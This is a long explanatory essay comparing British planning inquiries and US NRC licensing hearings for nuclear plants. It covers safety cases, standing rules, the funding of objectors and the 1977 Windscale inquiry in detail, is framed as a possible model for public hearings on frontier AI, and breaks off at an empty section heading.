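# Public inquiries and citizen challengers in nuclear licensing, and whether such hearings could work for frontier AI

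## What is decided in nuclear licensing, and where can outsiders object?

Through nuclear licensing, a state decides whether an organisation may build and run a nuclear plant. The applicant submits a technical account of the plant to a specialist regulator, whose engineers examine it. In Britain, the United States, West Germany and several other countries, people outside both bodies could also object before the decision became final. From the 1970s on, residents, local councils, environmental groups and dissident engineers did so, sometimes for years over a single plant. No public hearing of this kind precedes the release of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time), and the nuclear experience is some evidence on whether such hearings could work for AI.

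Every nuclear case involves deciding whether the plant would be safe enough, which is mostly a matter for engineers, and whether anyone should build it at all, in that place and at that price. In Britain, a regulator judged safety, and a government minister granted or refused planning consent, the general permission that any large building project needs. The United States had a single federal agency judge safety and environmental effects, and left it mainly to the states to decide whether the electricity was needed.

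### The safety case

In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its judgment on a document called the safety case. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. A safety case contains claims, for instance that the reactor will shut down if a cooling pump fails, along with the reasoning for each claim and the tests, calculations or operating records behind it. It must also show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

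The organisation legally responsible for the site, not the regulator, writes the safety case or has contractors write it, and answers for the result. An outsider who wants to challenge a plant's safety therefore starts from an account by the party with the most to gain from approval. ONR tries to offset this by expecting the writers to identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness, and to explain what they will do about any outstanding safety issue.

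ONR accepts that an early safety case consists largely of claims, principles and statements of intent, but expects fully developed arguments and evidence by the time the plant operates. The company needs an adequate case for each stage before it moves on to the next. Objectors can most easily stop a plant before construction begins, when much of the evidence does not yet exist.

### The British route

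The Windscale case of 1977 shows how a project reached a public inquiry, a hearing before an appointed inspector who takes evidence and reports to a minister. British Nuclear Fuels Limited, a state-owned company, wanted to build a plant at Windscale in Cumbria to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means separating the uranium and plutonium from the waste. Like any developer, it applied to the local authority for planning permission. On 25 March 1977 Peter Shore, the Secretary of State for the Environment, called in the application, which meant that he would decide it instead of the local authority.

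When the MP Robin Cook asked for the inquiry's terms of reference, Shore replied that planning inquiries did not have any as such. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, he had instead issued a statement on 5 April listing the points he then thought relevant. They covered the implications for public safety and "other aspects of the national interest", the environment, local amenities, road and rail traffic, jobs, and the housing and public services the project would require. The inspector could also hear evidence on any other matter he was satisfied was relevant, so the inquiry's scope was very wide.

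Shore wanted to hear about safety, but he asked for the plant's effects to be considered in light of the controls already available under other statutes, including the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which covered the safety of operations. An inspector could report that the danger to the public weighed against the project, but only the regulator (the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in the 1970s, now ONR) could grant or withhold a nuclear site licence.

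After the hearings, the inspector wrote a report with findings and a recommendation, and the minister decided. The minister could reject the recommendation but had to give written reasons. An objector could then challenge the decision in the High Court, but only for being unlawful, not for being unwise.

### The American route

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975 from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners head the NRC and oversee a large technical staff. Each plant in the generation that objectors fought in the 1970s and 1980s needed two approvals, a construction permit and later an operating licence.

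The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2020) describes the steps. The applicant submits a Safety Analysis Report with the design, data on the site and an analysis of hypothetical accidents. The staff compare it with the regulations and publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. They also prepare an environmental impact statement, and the public may comment on the draft. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel independent of the staff, sends its own opinion to the Commission. If the company receives a construction permit, it builds the plant, files a final version of its safety report, and goes through staff and committee review again for the operating licence.

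Outsiders may encounter two quite different hearings during licensing. The first is mandatory: the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to hold it before issuing a construction permit, whether or not anyone objects. This hearing long took place after the staff had finished reviewing the application, and served to confirm that their review was adequate (Exchange Monitor, 2026). In 2026 the NRC moved it to the early part of the review. The agency's stated aim, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), was to let the public give its views early "without the encumbrances of seeking a contested hearing". The NRC had already dropped two provisions prescribing which environmental findings the presiding officers had to make, in its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).

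Nearly all the serious challenges took place in contested hearings, which happen only if somebody petitions for one. The petitioner has to show standing, a legal right to take part that usually rests on living near enough to suffer harm, and has to put forward at least one acceptable contention, a specific claim that the application breaks a legal requirement. A petitioner who succeeds becomes an intervenor, with the rights of a full party. Anyone else may give the judges a written or oral statement, which goes into the record but does not count as evidence. The operating-licence stage has no automatic hearing, so if nobody challenges a plant, the decision rests on the staff's review.

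An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board presides over the hearing. It normally has a lawyer as chair and two members with technical training. The NRC employs these judges, but Tyson Smith notes in *Ecology Law Quarterly* that they are independent of the staff and have no stake in the outcome. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, a losing party appealed first to an appeal board and then, in some cases, to the commissioners. Appeals now go directly to the commissioners.

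In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, that outsiders can challenge a final licensing order in federal court only if the NRC admitted them as parties to the hearing. The case concerned a private storage facility for nuclear waste. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) reports that some of the losing challengers had sought admission and failed, while others had only commented on the environmental review and written to the Commission with their concerns.

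Critics noticed early that the two-step licence let companies start building before safety questions were settled. In 1961 the Supreme Court had allowed the AEC to issue construction permits before reaching a conclusive view on safety, and the NRC's later regulations let open questions wait if the agency had reasonable assurance that they would be resolved before the plant was complete. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a critical 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, argued that approval was close to inevitable by then because the company had already spent the money. Opponents of a plant in Indiana had made much the same argument to a federal appeals court in 1979. The judges conceded that the fear might "have practical force in some instances" but rejected it because they would not presume that officials would neglect their duty.

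In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, the combined licence, which authorises construction and, if certain conditions are met, operation. The main hearing comes before building starts, so outsiders no longer have to raise their main objections against a finished plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the company must carry out and the results it must obtain. Shortly before fuel loading, outsiders get one more chance to object, but only by showing that the plant has not met those criteria or will not meet them. An applicant can also rely on a site permit or a standard reactor design that the NRC has approved in advance, and nobody can then reopen the points settled in those approvals. Residents may therefore find that their chance to object to a nearby reactor's design passed years earlier, in a rulemaking that did not concern any particular site.

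### Parties, proof and questions

The roles in the two countries look alike. The applicant defends the project with its own witnesses, and objectors, or in America intervenors, attack it with theirs if they can find and pay any. The regulator's staff explain their review, but their role differs between the countries. In a British planning inquiry, the nuclear regulator gives expert evidence on a decision that someone else makes. In an NRC hearing, the staff are normally a party and have usually already concluded that the plant is acceptable, so an intervenor tends to face both the applicant and the staff as opponents. The staff may also choose not to take part as a party, according to the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026), an online text of the NRC's hearing rules. Under a new rule for proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, hearings start as soon as practicable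 after a board admits a contention and no longer wait for the staff's technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

Under the NRC's rules, the applicant bears the burden of proof, meaning it must convince the tribunal or lose. This helps intervenors less in practice than it might seem, because, as the 1980 note describes, compliance with the NRC's regulations creates a presumption that the plant is safe enough. To overcome it, an intervenor has to show something about this particular plant that casts doubt on the regulation. A general argument that the regulation is too weak is not enough. If a problem affects every reactor of a type, the staff may reserve it for separate proceedings, and the intervenor then has to establish a special link between the problem and the plant at hand. The note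 concludes that all this amounted to an "irrebuttable presumption" in favour of the agency. That is an advocate's phrase from the year after the Three Mile Island accident, but the mechanism it describes was real.

A planning inquiry has no burden of proof in this sense. The applicant opens and has the last word, and the minister weighs the inspector's report. British law does put the burden on the company in the safety case before the regulator, but objectors are not parties to that process.

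In both countries, witnesses on technical subjects generally submit their evidence in writing beforehand, often with a lawyer's help. Cross-examination, in which the opposing side questions the witness in person, is for finding out what the written evidence leaves out. Suppose an applicant's engineer has written that operators would close a valve within ten minutes. Counsel for the objectors can ask where the ten minutes came from, whether anyone timed a real crew, and what would happen if it took fifteen. If the engineer answers that the number was a design assumption, the tribunal has learned something that the document did not state. At a British inquiry, the inspector controls how far objectors without formal status may cross-examine witnesses. In most NRC hearings since 2004, the judges have asked the questions themselves, with the parties proposing some.

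### Advising and deciding

The deeper difference is that a British inspector advises a politician on whether a project should go ahead, while an American licensing board rules on whether an application meets existing rules. In a contested case, the board mostly confines itself to the points that intervenors have raised. In 1978 an NRC appeal board observed that it could take up a serious matter no party had raised, but only "sparingly and only in extraordinary circumstances". An inspector in Shore's system could take up any matter they found relevant.

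A residents' group might object that a proposed plant is not needed. At a British inquiry of the Windscale kind, the inspector would hear this objection, since need is plainly an aspect of the national interest. The group could call an economist and question the applicant's forecaster about the growth in demand he had assumed. The inspector might find that the forecast was too high and say so in his report. The minister could accept that finding and still approve the plant, perhaps because the government wanted to preserve a nuclear industry, but would have to answer to Parliament for the decision.

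If residents objected that a proposed reactor was not needed, an American licensing board would ask which legal requirement the application had broken. The safety regulations contain none about need, because an unneeded reactor can still be safe, so the judges would refuse to hear the objection in that form. A good lawyer could recast it, because the NRC's environmental review weighs a plant's benefits as well as its impacts. At the construction stage, the residents might contend that the applicant's analysis overstates the benefit because its demand forecast leaves out, say, the closure of a local steelworks. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that, under the rule of December 2026, they would have to identify the legal requirement at issue and state whether they were alleging an inadequacy or an omission. If the board admitted the contention and the residents proved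 it, the likely result would be a corrected forecast, since the environmental statute requires the agency to examine consequences but lets it accept them. If they waited for the operating licence, they would probably get nothing, because in 1982 the NRC excluded need from ordinary hearings at that stage. The judges would most likely refer them to their state's utility regulator.

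## Who may take part, and who pays?

The American residents in the example of the unneeded plant would first have had to show standing, because a licensing board will not consider even a good contention from someone who lacks it. A British inspector would have taken their names and given them a place in the timetable.

### Standing before a licensing board

The Atomic Energy Act gives a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected", a phrase the NRC interprets. NRC rules in the eCFR require a petitioner to describe their property, financial or other interest and how the decision could affect it. Licensing boards decide whether that interest qualifies by applying the federal courts' test for who may sue, which requires injury, causation and redress.

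Injury means a real and personal harm, such as a risk to the petitioner's health or land. Opposition to nuclear power in general does not qualify. Causation means that the harm would come from the licence in dispute, so a petitioner who fears a reactor already running on the site cannot oppose a second one on that ground unless the second adds to the danger. Redress means that a ruling in the petitioner's favour could prevent or reduce the harm. The harm must also be of a kind that the nuclear or environmental statutes exist to prevent. In 1976, in a case about the planned Pebble Springs plant in Oregon, the Commission held that a customer's interest in lower electricity bills did not meet this test.

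An ordinary resident could hardly ever prove that a possible reactor accident would injure them in particular. When a company applies to build or operate a power reactor, the NRC therefore presumes that anyone who lives or regularly spends time within about 50 miles has standing. This presumption comes from the agency's past decisions, not the standing rule itself. In 2009 the company behind a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland argued that the presumption was inconsistent with the federal courts' stricter approach, but the commissioners kept it. For smaller matters, such as a change to an existing licence, the NRC presumes harm only within the distance at which the activity has an obvious potential to cause it, which may be a few miles.

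An organisation can claim an injury of its own, but most groups base their standing on their members. Such a group must name at least one member who would have standing alone, show that the member has authorised it to act, and pursue an interest that fits its purpose. A national organisation with lawyers in Washington can therefore enter a case in Georgia through one member who lives 20 miles from the reactor.

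A state, county, city or federally recognised tribe need not show standing if the reactor lies within its boundaries, but it must still submit an admissible contention and act through a single representative. A government that does not want to become a party can ask to take part as an interested government. It may then offer evidence, and question witnesses where the parties may do so, without having to take a side.

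Everybody else may make a short, unsworn statement, which the NRC calls a limited appearance. The judges decide whether to allow these statements and for how long, and nobody cross-examines the speaker. People can also speak at the mandatory hearing. Under the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), which took effect on 8 June 2026, this hearing comes about 30 days after the agency dockets an application (formally accepts it for review), according to the American Nuclear Society. Speaking on either occasion does not make anyone a party.

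### A resident at 30 miles and one at 300

A woman who lives 30 miles from the site of a proposed reactor normally has at least 60 days to file a petition after the NRC publishes its notice. She can establish standing in an afternoon. She gives her name, address and telephone number and explains that she lives within 50 miles of the site, and the board presumes the rest. She doesn't need to estimate the dose she might receive. Her contention will take far more work, because she must cite the parts of the application that she disputes and set out the facts or expert opinion on which she relies.

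A man who lives 300 miles from the plant gets no presumption. If he argued that a severe accident could carry radioactive material to his town, the board would ask how it could reach him in harmful amounts. He would need a calculation to answer, and in practice an expert to make it. Without that calculation, the board would probably call the injury speculative and refuse to let him take part. If he owned a cabin 20 miles from the plant and spent most weekends there, he could rely on the presumption, as the woman does.

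He has one other route under the rules as they stood in July 2026. Once somebody else has won a hearing, the board has discretion to admit him without standing. It weighs how much he would help build a sound record against factors such as the delay he might cause and whether an existing party already represents his interest. A retired reactor engineer would have a fair argument for admission, but a worried layman would not. In March 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish this route, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the final rule left the requirements for standing unchanged, so the woman is unaffected. The man should check whether discretionary admission survived before he relies on it in any case the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026.

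### What a refused petitioner can still do

In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to store used reactor fuel in Andrews County, Texas, starting with at least 5,000 metric tons and allowing for up to 40,000. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in west Texas, petitioned to intervene. After two days of oral argument on several petitions, the licensing board ruled that Fasken had not met the requirements, and the commissioners agreed. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in January 2023. Fasken was also one of the challengers that lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the ruling that reserves court challenges for admitted parties.

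Texas never sought admission to the hearing, but it commented on the draft environmental impact statement, as did Fasken. The NRC granted the licence in September 2021. Texas and Fasken then sued in another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, which cancelled the licence in 2023, ruling that the NRC had no power to license private fuel stores away from reactors.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 18 June 2025 without deciding whether the NRC had the power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the six-justice majority, three of whom were appointed by Republican presidents and three by Democrats. He relied on the wording of the Hobbs Act, the 1950 statute that governs appeals against NRC licences. It allows a "party aggrieved" to go to court, whereas the general statute on challenges to federal agencies uses the word "person". Under the Atomic Energy Act, an affected person becomes a party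 only when the Commission admits them. Kavanaugh compared people who only comment to outsiders who file a brief in someone else's lawsuit.

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that the licensing proceeding included the safety and environmental reviews as well as the hearing, since the NRC had to finish all of them before it could issue a licence. The agency had invited comments on the environmental review, answered those of Texas and Fasken in its final statement, and relied on that statement in the licence. He argued that this made both of them parties. He also objected that the NRC's own admission rules, which might be unlawful, now determined who could challenge the agency in court.

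Kavanaugh answered that the charge "rings hollow", since a court can review the refusal. A refused petitioner may appeal to the commissioners and then ask a federal appeals court to overturn the refusal. If the court does so, the petitioner becomes a party and can challenge the licence. This safeguard is real but narrow, because the court reviews whether the petition met the NRC's rules, not whether the licence was lawful. In the Andrews County case, according to a brief that Gorsuch quoted, the agency had "effectively denied all third-party participation". If the NRC turns away every outsider and the courts uphold the refusals, nobody can contest the licence itself.

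Petitioners who want to challenge the NRC's hearing rules must do so when they appeal a refusal to admit them. Fasken told the Supreme Court that the NRC's requirements for contentions were stricter than the Atomic Energy Act allows. The Court declined to consider this because Fasken had not raised it in the D.C. Circuit, which had rejected the same argument from other challengers in 1990, and had not appealed further after losing there. *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste* (Haemer, 2025) opens with the old warning that bad advocacy can lose a case, and says that it perhaps applied here.

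### Britain's open door

British planning inquiries have no equivalent of the standing test. The procedural rules entitle the applicant, the local planning authority and a few others, such as owners of the land, to appear. The inspector may let anyone else appear, and the modern rules forbid refusing unreasonably. Someone living 300 miles away could therefore speak, as could a national group with no member near the site. West Germany also let people object wherever they lived, though those who missed the deadline could be permanently barred from raising their objections.

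Taking part also helped British objectors to reach the courts. In *Turner v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1973), the High Court held that people whom an inspector had allowed to speak could challenge the minister's decision, even though they had no legal right to appear at the inquiry. The statute used the phrase "person aggrieved", which Kavanaugh contrasted with the wording of the Hobbs Act.

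Open participation leaves the inspector to sort relevant evidence from irrelevant during the hearing, whereas an American board does much of that work beforehand. It also does not give challengers a witness who can dispute a calculation of how a reactor core would behave in an accident.

### Who paid

On 16 May 1977, a month before the Windscale inquiry opened, two MPs asked Peter Shore whether the objectors would receive public money. He refused (Hansard, 1977). He said that parties to an inquiry normally paid their own costs, and that successive governments had accepted a 1964 report on the subject by the Council on Tribunals, an official body that supervised such procedures. He also said he was confident that the inspector and his expert assessors would investigate all the relevant issues "thoroughly and impartially" in the public interest.

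Precedent was a weak reason in a case like Windscale, since the 1964 policy covered inquiries in general, most of them about much smaller matters. Shore's confidence in the inspector is a better reason, because the public need not pay a second investigator if the inspector already investigates for them. But an inspector hears evidence that others have prepared, and the applicant had most of the expertise on reprocessing.

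The government again refused to fund objectors at the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, which opened in January 1983. The applicant, the Central Electricity Generating Board, was a public body that recovered its costs through electricity bills. Local councils could spend public money on their cases, but voluntary groups had to raise their own funds.

The US Congress debated paying intervenors in 1974, while working on the law that created the NRC. The Senate approved a provision to reimburse them, but negotiators from the two houses dropped it. In 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, advised that the NRC could pay for participation it needed to reach a decision. Later that year the commissioners declined to set up a general funding programme and left the question to Congress.

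In the act that funded the NRC for the 1981 financial year, Congress forbade the agency to pay the expenses of intervening parties. The NRC also suspended its scheme for giving intervenors free transcripts, which had only just begun. In 1992 Congress extended the ban to later years. The ban covers only the government's money, so a Texas utility applying for a licence could still make payments in 1988 to settle the dispute over its Comanche Peak plant.

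American intervenors at least do not need a lawyer. The NRC's proposal of March 2026 would have barred non-lawyers from representing organisations, but the agency dropped the ban after public comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

Canada funds public participation. Ontario's Porter commission did so in the 1970s, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, has run a permanent programme since 2011. Members of the public, Indigenous communities and organisations can apply for money to review documents, hire experts and attend hearings. A committee separate from the regulator's staff assesses whether each applicant would provide information useful to the regulator. The regulator recovers the cost of the programme from the companies it licenses. Canadian hearings are also easier to join than American ones.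 A person may intervene if they have an interest in the matter or useful expertise, so a retired engineer who lives 300 miles from the plant could qualify.

### Should the public pay?

Supporters of funding argue that the sides are unequal. A utility recovers the cost of its lawyers and witnesses from its customers, and a state-owned applicant recovers it from the public, so citizens who object help to pay for the case they oppose as well as their own. Opponents of funding answer, as Shore did, that the public already pays impartial officials to examine the application. That answer is stronger in Britain than in the United States, where those officials usually oppose the objectors at the hearing.

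Money also affects which evidence a tribunal examines. In the United States, an intervenor must support a contention with facts or expert opinion to have it admitted, so a group with a sound suspicion but no engineer may never reach a hearing. The usual objection to funding intervenors is that it would produce more litigation and little more insight. The law firm Orrick, whose clients include energy companies, writes that problems with contested hearings "are often disconnected from any material safety or environmental issue". A funder can partly address this by paying for specific technical work rather than a campaign, as the Canadian programme tries to do. The case for funding more hearings depends heavily on whether past hearings improved plants or mainly delayed them, which can be checked against the record.

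Some opponents of public funding for challengers argue that taxpayers should not have to finance causes they reject. But governments routinely do this when they provide legal aid, and a levy on licence holders would largely avoid the problem. The objection that funding causes delay is harder to answer. A funded challenger can pursue points that an unfunded one would have to abandon, and some of those points will be bad. Shared representation can reduce the delay. The NRC already requires groups that sponsor the same contention to appoint one representative, and a funder could require this too. Funded challenges would probably still take longer than unfunded ones.

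A regulator that chooses which groups receive grants can favour its milder critics, and groups that depend on grants may soften their criticism. An independent committee reduces this danger, but under Canada's arrangement the groups still depend on the regulator, which sets the budget.

The NRC has preferred to make hearings cheaper. In its March 2026 proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, it estimated that the changes would save the public, the industry and the government a combined $51.7 million over five years. Shorter proceedings and less paperwork help a small group, but it still has to pay for its expert. The proposal would also have required more argument on the merits before the judges decided whether to admit a contention, so a petitioner would have had to spend more on experts with no assurance of a hearing. The NRC dropped that requirement from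 the final rule.

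## What did the Windscale inquiry of 1977 change?

The objectors at Windscale failed to stop the plant, and British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL) got its permission in 1978 and opened the plant in 1994. But they obtained a set of measurements that nobody had made before, fifteen recommendations to BNFL and the government, and a debate in the House of Commons. They also persuaded the inspector on one of their main points, that Britain had no early need for the plant's plutonium.

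### The plan and the hearing

The Windscale works had reprocessed metal fuel since 1952, at first to make plutonium for weapons and later mostly from Magnox reactors, Britain's oldest type of nuclear power station. The newer advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) burned uranium oxide sealed in stainless steel, and a tonne of spent oxide fuel was about ten times as radioactive as a tonne of spent metal fuel. BNFL proposed the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, or THORP, to handle up to 1,200 tonnes of spent oxide fuel a year. That was about double what British reactors would need, and the rest would come from foreign customers, especially Japan.

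BNFL first applied in June 1976. The county's planning committee leaned towards approval but referred the case to Peter Shore. In December the press gave prominent coverage to a leak of radioactive water from a storage silo at the site, and Shore announced that he would call in the part of the application concerning the oxide plant. *After Parker*, a defence of the inquiry by Greenhalgh, a former director of the British Nuclear Forum, describes this as unsurprising given the publicity. BNFL withdrew that part and resubmitted it separately in March 1977, and Shore called in the new application.

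The inspector was a High Court judge, and opposing counsel cross-examined witnesses, who gave evidence on oath. The hearings opened in Whitehaven on 14 June 1977 and closed on 4 November. Parker (1978), in *The Windscale Inquiry*, counted 146 witnesses and some 1,500 documents over 100 days. Sir Frederick Warner, a chemical engineer, and Sir Edward Pochin, a radiobiologist, advised the judge as assessors. Pochin was a former chairman of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommended dose limits several objectors were attacking. Greenhalgh reports that the assessors asked few questions in public and seemed mainly to explain technical points to the judge in private. The objectors therefore had no chance to test what Pochin told him.

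By BNFL's count, the objectors took 40 of the inquiry's 100 days and BNFL took 30. The objectors called 84 witnesses, without public funding, while BNFL called 17. The objectors included Friends of the Earth, the Town and Country Planning Association, the Network for Nuclear Concern, Windscale Appeal and the government of the Isle of Man, which was worried about its fisheries.

Parker began by asking three questions. Should British oxide fuel be reprocessed in Britain at all? If so, should it be done at Windscale? And if so, should the plant be twice the size Britain needed, so that it could also take foreign fuel? BNFL answered yes to all three. The objectors' answers ranged from no to "not yet" to yes with conditions. Parker refused evidence that might help a terrorist or a would-be nuclear power, so he could not examine how BNFL guarded its plutonium.

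### Need, cost and plutonium

Friends of the Earth asked for a delay of at least ten years in oxide reprocessing. BNFL said the plant would keep open the option of fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and can make more of it than they consume. The objectors largely won this argument. Parker calculated that the plutonium from Magnox fuel, about 55 tonnes, would be enough to start up eight large fast breeders, and concluded that on plutonium grounds alone oxide reprocessing could wait at least five years and possibly ten or more.

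He recommended approval on different grounds. He thought it wrong to bury spent fuel whole, because 100 tonnes of plutonium buried in it would take 244,000 years to decay to the 0.1 tonne that reprocessing would leave in the waste at the start. He therefore thought Britain would have to reprocess the fuel eventually. Until then it would have to store the fuel, and tests that the Atomic Energy Authority completed during the inquiry found corrosion that could penetrate the steel cladding of AGR fuel after three or four years in a pond. A later start would also mean a bigger plant and less experienced operators. He concluded that if Britain would need the plant at some time, it should not delay building it.

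That last step is the weak one. BNFL accepted that it could develop long-term storage, though it said this would take many years, but Parker saw little value in the research because he had already decided against burying whole fuel. Friends of the Earth complained afterwards that he treated whatever BNFL wanted to do as feasible and whatever the objectors wanted as unproven. The complaint has some merit, because Parker confidently predicted that BNFL could turn liquid waste into glass, which it had not yet shown at full scale. His reason was that tanks of Magnox waste already existed and somebody would have to solidify them. That is a reason to expect glassmaking to work, but it does not count against storage.

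BNFL's first evidence on cost was thin, and Parker agreed with the objectors who criticised it. Its later figures put the cost of reprocessing to British electricity boards at £260,000 a tonne, or £200,000 after crediting the recovered uranium at $30 a pound. Dry storage would cost £225,000 a tonne and pond storage £150,000. THORP was therefore cheaper than storage only if ponds were ruled out, and Parker ruled them out on the basis of corrosion tests. BNFL also argued that stored fuel would need reprocessing later anyway, which would bring the total cost to £615,000. Parker accepted that, purely as a source of uranium and plutonium, the plant would not break even until uranium reached about $80 a pound, more than twice the price at the time.

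Peter Chapman, an energy researcher at the Open University who appeared for Friends of the Earth, reworked the figures with future costs and income discounted to present values. He found no economic case unless four conditions all held: uranium at $60 a pound or more, reuse of the plutonium in ordinary reactors within ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent instead of the Treasury's 10, and all the foreign contracts BNFL hoped for. BNFL replied that he had overstated its running costs about fivefold by wrongly assuming that the price quoted to the Japanese left out depreciation. Parker sided with BNFL. Nobody cross-examined either side on this, because BNFL had produced its figures too late for Chapman to deal with them in the witness box, and it answered his memorandum on the 98th day, after the objectors' closing speeches.

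Friends of the Earth argued that returning separated plutonium to foreign customers would shorten their path to a nuclear weapon. It wanted Britain to follow President Carter, who in April 1977 had indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. Parker read the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for help with civil nuclear power. When they signed, almost everyone expected that help to include plutonium. Walter Patterson, the leading witness for Friends of the Earth, conceded under Parker's questioning that withholding plutonium would offend the spirit of the treaty. Parker added that a refusal would give other countries an immediate reason to build their own plants, while THORP would return no plutonium for at least ten years.

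### Radiation and Alice Stewart's data

The Town and Country Planning Association called Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist, as a witness. With two colleagues she had studied the records of workers at Hanford, the American plutonium works, and concluded that low doses of radiation might cause up to 20 times as many cancers as the official estimates implied. If she was right, the dose limits were far too lax. She argued that the decision on the plant should wait until experts had settled the question.

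Parker examined the statistics himself and gave three examples of what troubled him. Among the 3,520 dead workers Stewart's team had studied, 66 per cent of those who died of cancer had been exposed to radiation, against 61.1 per cent of those who died of other causes. An American statistician, Ethel Gilbert, split the same workers by length of employment, and the gap vanished. Among those employed for under two years, the exposed share was 33.9 per cent for both causes of death. Among the rest, it was 87.4 per cent for cancer and 87.6 per cent for other causes. Stewart told the inquiry that Gilbert's figures could not add up, but the two sets of figures agree if about 60 per cent of the cancer deaths and only 51 per cent of the others came from the longer-serving group. Parker worked out the algebra and asked for a new table, which he received on the last day and which confirmed Gilbert's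 result.

The second example was a measure of the link between cancer and total dose, adjusted for age at death. Stewart's team had put it at 0.46, with a margin of 0.22. Cross-examination showed that if one man in his sixties had lived to his seventieth birthday, the figure would have dropped to 0.32, too low to be significant. Parker admitted that he might be "flying in the face of statistical theory", but he would not rely on a result whose significance depended on one man's age at death. The third was a comparison with the general population that used American cancer rates for 1960, although most of the deaths came later and the rates had been rising. Stewart first defended the choice of year as careful, then retreated from that position.

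This was careful work for a judge without statistical training, and it shows how much cross-examination can reveal about a scientific paper in a few hours. But longer service usually means a larger accumulated dose, so Gilbert's split may have hidden part of any real effect along with the spurious one. A panel of epidemiologists would probably have pursued this. Parker also gave considerable weight to the doubts of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist called by the same association, who said he did not fully understand the paper.

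Parker's broader answer to Stewart, which did not depend on her data, was that experts would always disagree about something, so waiting for agreement would mean never deciding. He also reasoned that if the ICRP or the British authorities tightened the limits, BNFL would have to comply whatever its planning permission said, or abandon the plant if it could not. Later history mostly supports him on this. By 1990 the ICRP had cut its limit for the public to a fifth of the 1977 figure and raised its estimate of the cancer risk roughly fourfold, chiefly because of new work on the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. So the official estimate had been too low, but by much less than Stewart's upper figure implied. Parker had written that he would find the risk tolerable even if it were ten times higher than he assumed.

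Parker was more inventive in dealing with local fears, and had measurements taken while the hearings went on. When an objector suggested that radioactive tritium had reached the lakes that supply Manchester, BNFL sampled one of them overnight and found less than a ten-thousandth of the permitted level. At Ravenglass, a village near the works, the parties first told him there was not enough time for a useful study of airborne plutonium. He asked them to reconsider, and they agreed on a month of air sampling, which gave averages below 0.5 per cent of the ICRP's limits. Seventeen local volunteers who ate fish from the Irish Sea had their bodies scanned for caesium, and the highest reading corresponded to about 8 per cent of the dose limit. Parker acknowledged that such short tests could not establish anyone's yearly exposure, only whether the existing estimates were wildly wrong.

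The objectors were also right about some things. Caesium discharges to the sea had risen from 12,060 curies in 1969 to 141,377 in 1975 because fuel was corroding in the ponds, and Parker agreed that BNFL had acted late. He also found that too many workers had received doses near or above the limits. The county had already approved a treatment plant for the pond water before the inquiry began, so the objectors cannot take credit for the later fall in caesium discharges.

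### The recommendations and the votes

Parker reported on 26 January 1978 in favour of the plant. He added fifteen recommendations, and Shore answered them one by one in May, a week before the final Commons vote. According to Hansard, the government accepted twelve at once and the "underlying purpose" of the other three.

BNFL agreed to offer radiation scans to local people and to rehearse its safety procedures. It also agreed to design THORP so that equipment for trapping krypton-85, a radioactive gas, could be added when reasonably practicable, but it never fitted the equipment. Shore accepted in principle that an independent person should check security. He put off a decision on a single inspectorate for radioactive discharges, and England and Wales did not get a unified pollution inspectorate until 1987. Parker had also recommended that every significant radioactive substance have its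 own discharge limit. Shore replied that the departments already did this for liquid waste, although Parker had found that the authorisation in force since 1970 set individual limits for only two substances.

One recommendation concerned who had a right to a hearing when ministers proposed to change BNFL's discharge limits. The company had this right, but the local councils did not. Parker thought this indefensible and remarked that no objector had noticed it, despite all their pleas for public participation.

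The Commons debated the report on 22 March and supported the government by 186 votes to 56, although Shore had not wanted a vote at that stage. Shore then made a special development order, a legal instrument that itself granted planning permission, so that MPs could reject it. On 15 May the Liberal leader, David Steel, moved that the government withdraw the order. He pointed out that Parker had found no need to hurry for the sake of fast breeders, and that the United States had just persuaded some 40 countries to study the risks of the fuel cycle together. He doubted that MPs could ever reverse the decision once money was being spent, and cited the airliner Concorde, whose estimated cost had risen from at most £170 million in 1962 to £1,137 million (Hansard, 1978). Shore replied that nothing was beyond all reasonable doubt and that ministers had to use the knowledge they had. The motion failed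 by 224 votes to 80.

### Wynne's charge

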